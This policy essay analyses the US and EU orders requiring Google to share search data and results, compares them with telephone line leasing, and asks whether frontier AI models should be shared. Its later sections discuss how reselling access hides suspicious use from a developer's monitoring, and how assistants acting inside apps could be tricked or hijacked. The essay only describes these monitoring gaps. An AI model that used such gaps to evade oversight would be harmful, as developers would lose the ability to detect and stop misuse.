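Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, but ordered it to share data with rivals. He reasoned that sharing would "deny Google the fruits of its exclusionary acts". A search engine improves by recording what people type and which results they click, so a company that keeps users away from its rivals also deprives them of data that would help them improve.

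Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), Google must give qualified competitors:

- part of its index of the web, including each page's address, when Google last visited it and a spam score;
- the records of users' behaviour behind two of its ranking systems, at least twice during the life of the judgment;
- finished search results and text advertisements, which a rival can show to its own users under a five-year licence.

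Google does not have to share its algorithms. It must supply the data at marginal cost, the direct cost of providing one more unit. It must supply the results and advertisements on financial terms no worse than those its other customers get.

The definition of a competitor includes any company that offers, or might start offering, a generative AI product whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept audits, show a plan to invest and compete in search or against it, and pose no risk to national security. It must requalify every year. The Justice Department's lawyer had urged Mehta not to limit the group too much, according to Courthouse News. Google (2025) wanted a narrower definition and a ban on reselling the data. Mehta imposed the ban, though he or his technical committee can make exceptions.

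That committee has five experts. The Justice Department, a group of states and Google choose one each, and those three choose the other two. Google pays for the committee, which can question Google's staff and read its source code. The committee also audits the companies that receive data. This avoids the main fault of the Gujarat pollution audits, because neither Google nor the recipients can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

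The limit on borrowed results is the clearest departure from the telephone rules. In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for up to 40 per cent of its annual American queries, and the share falls over five years so that rivals learn to operate without Google. But the limit covers only Google, so a rival could use Microsoft's Bing for the rest of its queries and build very little itself, as long as its investment plan satisfied the officials each year.

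The limit also depends on what counts as a query. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion American prompts a year, and 300 million of them need a web search. If every prompt is a query, the limit is 400 million, more than the chatbot needs. If only the searches are queries, it is 120 million. Mehta left how to measure queries for later. He also excluded "synthetic" queries without defining them. Chatbots usually write their own searches on the user's behalf, so a strict reading could exclude most of what AI companies want.

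In May 2026, Mehta declined to suspend the sharing orders during the appeal because sharing was still months away (MLex, 2026). The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. Google has since complained that the enforcers want more than Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

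Both sides have appealed. Google says it won its customers on merit, while the enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) thinks the penalties in this case and a parallel one on advertising fall well short of the offences. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

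### The European version

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer anonymised search data to rival search engines since March 2024. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries. These rare queries are the data that small search engines most lack. The full dataset for one quarter cost a company with revenue between €50 million and €500 million about €3.3 million, and was on average four and a half months old. After two years, these terms had attracted one licensee, which had bought a small sample, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* (2026).

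In July 2026 the European Commission wrote detailed terms itself. Google must now remove a query from the data it shares if the query contains a name, number or word that 50 or fewer signed-in users have searched for, or if it is unusually long. By the Commission's figures, this removes 10 to 20 per cent of unique queries. Under the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), an applicant for the data must run a search service, which can be part of a chatbot, with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have run the service there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. Recipients may use the data to improve search, including the searches a chatbot runs to check its answers, but not to train general-purpose AI models. The American licence limits recipients to serving users through search, search advertisements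 or AI products, which leaves more room for argument about whether they may train models on the data.

The price is the added cost of sharing, plus a return no higher than Google's cost of capital. Google can charge more to the very largest recipients, which probably include the leading AI developers. Each recipient also pays an equal share of the common start-up costs, based on the number of companies that have begun an audit or passed the eligibility check within the first six months. If those costs were €10 million (an invented figure), each company would owe €500,000 with twenty early applicants and €2 million with five. Companies that wait to see whether the data is useful therefore raise the price for everyone.

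Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that any price this low gives the owner an incentive to delay sharing or to degrade what it shares, because it earns almost nothing from sharing and helps its rivals by doing it. American entrants made the same complaint about the Bells. The article also objects that no independent auditor checks Google's costs, whereas European telephone regulators built their own cost models. The objection is fair, though the Commission can audit the costs itself.

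Google tried to influence the rules during the public consultation by contacting more than 60 outside parties. At least 30 of them then made submissions or contacted the Commission, mostly with similar views, and Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. Here the incumbent engaged in compliance navigation before any entrant had received the new data, whereas the telephone precedent suggests looking for it among the entrants.

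A second decision on the same day covers Android phones, which about 60 per cent of EU users have. Google must open 11 functions, most of them by 1 August 2027, to rival AI assistants on terms comparable to those for its own assistant, Gemini (BTW Media, 2026). Rival assistants will be able to wake on a spoken command and act inside other apps, for instance to book a taxi. Google may not charge for this access (PPC Land, *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*, 2026).

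Google is appealing both decisions, which it says expose private searches and "weaken vital security protections on Android" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, and Google must start sharing search data in January 2027.

### Compared with the leased platform

| | Leased telephone platform | US search order | EU search data | EU Android access |
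|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Cost of an ideally efficient network (TELRIC) | Data at marginal cost; results and ads on the terms other customers get | Added cost of sharing, plus a capped return | Free |
| Expiry | None | February 2032, unless extended | Five years for each recipient | While Google remains under the Act |
| Duty to build | None | Investment plan, checked yearly; falling limit on borrowed results | Audited plan to develop the recipient's own search engine | None, but the rival needs its own assistant |
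| Who qualifies | Any carrier that asked | Search and AI companies that pass security and investment checks | Search services, including chatbots, above a minimum size | Rival AI assistants |

The search orders are at least as generous to rivals on price as the telephone rules were, since TELRIC allowed for capital costs and overheads, while the marginal cost of copying a file is close to zero. But a leased telephone line could serve only one household, whereas every rival can use the same data at once while Google keeps using it. Google also collects the data as a by-product of a business that already pays for it, so a low price should weaken its incentive to invest by less than low rents might have weakened the Bells'.

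The bigger difference is in what recipients can do with what they get. A platform carrier could sell a finished telephone service under its own name the same week. A recipient of European search data cannot resell the data or even look up answers in it for users, so it has to build something with the data first. American syndication is closer to the platform because it provides finished results, but it does so at a commercial price and in volumes that fall each year.

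The expiry dates are also not firm. Mehta's judgment lasts six years, but a syndication licence lasts five years from signing, so a licence signed in 2029 would run past the end of the judgment. He did not specify who would then enforce the limit. In Europe, the Commission can revisit the five-year maximum if it proves too short, as recipients will certainly argue.

### A firm built to qualify

In the European scheme, a company that existed mainly to qualify would be under two years old, with a little over €50 million from investors and a little over 50,000 users. It would do very well in its audit but have a mediocre search engine. Under the size conditions, an established company that added a search service last year fails both the two-year test and the start-up test. A new subsidiary with €51 million might pass, unless officials treated parent and subsidiary as one undertaking, as EU competition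 law usually does. Wolters Kluwer points out that the funding test also excludes entrants with good technology and little capital.

At Google's old price, a year of the full data was worth about €13 million to a mid-sized buyer. If the regulated price came to €1 million (again an invented figure), the gap would be €12 million a year. But such a company can't sell the data, so it can collect that money only by attracting users, or perhaps by selling itself to someone who wants access. That last possibility is why Google asked for the right to suspend access after a change of ownership. In the profit condition, *g* is large and *q* is close to zero.

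No such company has come to light, but that is weak evidence because neither order has yet delivered much data to anyone. The companies showing interest have existing businesses. One of them, the search engine Ecosia, says it is ready to use the data from the first day, according to IT-Online. Once the data flows, the warning signs will be recipients whose investment plans stay the same from year to year and auditors who never fail anyone. The European rules are weaker on audits than the American ones, because the recipient must supply its own audit report and presumably hires the auditor.

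### Renting a frontier model

No similar duty yet applies to frontier models or computing power, but the idea has serious advocates. Tom Wheeler's proposal to open computing, models and distribution on fair terms is the most direct. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, argues that the markets for chips, cloud computing and models are concentrated, and that governments should apply the tools they once used on railways and utilities, including rules against discrimination and publicly owned alternatives. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, argues that the market for models tends toward concentration because a model is expensive to develop and cheap to run.

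Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and each customer costs $20 a year to serve. Over one year, a developer with 100 million customers has an average cost of $40 a customer, and one with 10 million has an average cost of $220. The smaller developer cannot match the larger one's price. This argument justified unbundling the local telephone line, and it is a good one for AI if the market is heading towards one or two suppliers. Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that the market has not yet reached that point.

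Objections to these orders come largely from telephone law. Justice Stephen Breyer, in a passage that Nuechterlein and Shelanski quote, expected real competition to emerge "in the unshared, not the shared, portions of the enterprise". In 2004 Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court in *Verizon v. Trinko*, a case about the Bells' treatment of entrants, that forced sharing may reduce the incentive to invest for the monopolist, the rival or both. He also wrote that it makes courts act as central planners and set prices, which they are ill suited to do.

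The pricing problem would be worse for models than it was for telephones. If the regulator sets the price in the example at the $20 running cost, the developer can't recover the $2 billion. At $40, the developer recovers it only if the model sells as well as expected. Some training runs also fail. If half do, revenue from each successful model must cover two runs, or $4 billion, but a rival with a right of access would lease only the successes. Critics of TELRIC described this option to wait, which would be very valuable for a product that may be obsolete within a year.

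Governments have options for computing power that don't require them to regulate its price. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers computing time, much of it donated by companies, and California's SB 53 started the planning process for a public computing cluster. The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers, as number portability did for telephone customers, and is due to ban switching fees from January 2027.

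### Sharing something dangerous

A telephone entrant that leased a line could lose its investors' money, but the line was harmless. Sharing a frontier model with strong hacking abilities is more dangerous, because each additional organisation that holds it is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. If each holder had a 1 per cent chance a year of losing a copy, the yearly risk of at least one loss would be 1 per cent with one holder, 4.9 per cent with five and 18 per cent with twenty. The real figures are unknown, but firms that needed a legal right to get the model are likely to be smaller than its developer and to spend less on security.

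A regulator could instead require hosted access, which keeps the model on the developer's computers. Toby Shevlane made the general case for this in *Structured Access* (2022), arguing that a developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it and cut them off. A resale duty weakens both powers. A reseller sends thousands of customers' requests through one account, so a pattern that would look suspicious in one person's use is hidden among other customers' requests. The reseller may also attract customers by being more permissive than the developer.

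Cutting off a reseller could be slow as well. Under the American search judgment, if Google thinks a rival has broken its advertising licence and the government challenges Google's planned response in court, Google must wait at least two weeks before acting, unless the court rules sooner. This delay is a sensible protection against a monopolist looking for excuses, but it would be far too long if someone were using a resold AI model to attack a hospital.

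Somebody must also decide who is safe to share with, and it should not be the owner. The Commission lets Google check whether an applicant is under the control of a risky foreign state, a judgement that Wolters Kluwer thinks belongs to governments. Google also claimed that its engineers had re-identified several people from the Commission's proposed data in under two hours. The Commission replied that these were hand-picked worst cases, produced by experts with unlimited computing and without the contractual safeguards. It still tightened the rules, raising one privacy threshold from 50 users to 1,000. So the objection was partly sound, though it also served Google's interests. A regulator would face the same problem if an AI developer refused access on safety grounds, but with less evidence and more at stake.

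Of these orders, the Android decision comes closest to this problem. An assistant that can act inside other apps can do damage if someone tricks or hijacks it, and more assistants will have that ability. The Commission says its safeguards protect privacy and security, but nobody will know how well they do so until 2027.

Critics of the telephone platform complained that entrants rented when they should have built. For frontier models, a safety regulator might prefer renting, because each company that leases a model is one fewer racing to train its own. The search orders' remedies against arbitrage, such as investment plans and falling limits, would push more companies into training. I think this is the strongest reason not to copy them for frontier models. But a lease with no duty to build also attracts firms that profit only from the margin between the lease price and the resale price, so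 a regulator would have to choose between more companies training models and more arbitrage.

### Researchers and defenders

Giving researchers access avoids most of the difficulty of setting a price, because they don't sell anything. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of use deter independent testing because researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. They asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith work. This promise would protect people who already have access but wouldn't force developers to grant more access.

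European law goes further. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to help. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give data to vetted researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A national regulator vets the researchers, so the platform cannot choose who studies it. This seems the better approach for AI models, although a university laboratory may be easier to break into than an AI company.

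How much danger such access adds depends on what people can already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, made this point and found too little evidence to say how much openly available models added to most kinds of misuse. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of the time, but it is much harder to apply to a model like Mythos, which the American government restricted within weeks of its announcement.

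Defenders are a harder case than researchers. Early access to a model lets maintainers of important software find and fix its weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them. Most of the benefit comes from the first few partners, because a small number of organisations maintain the software that nearly everyone uses. Each later partner protects fewer people but adds about as much risk of a leak, so the list of partners should be fairly short.

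But many defenders are businesses. A security company with two months' access to a model that its competitors lack can sell protection they cannot match, so defender status would be worth money. If an agency granted that status on the basis of paperwork, some firms would specialise in producing it. The survival test would then be whether those firms kept their customers once every security company had the model. An agency could make the status less valuable by requiring partners to report the flaws they find, free of charge, to whoever maintains the software, and by choosing partners based on the software they themselves maintain.
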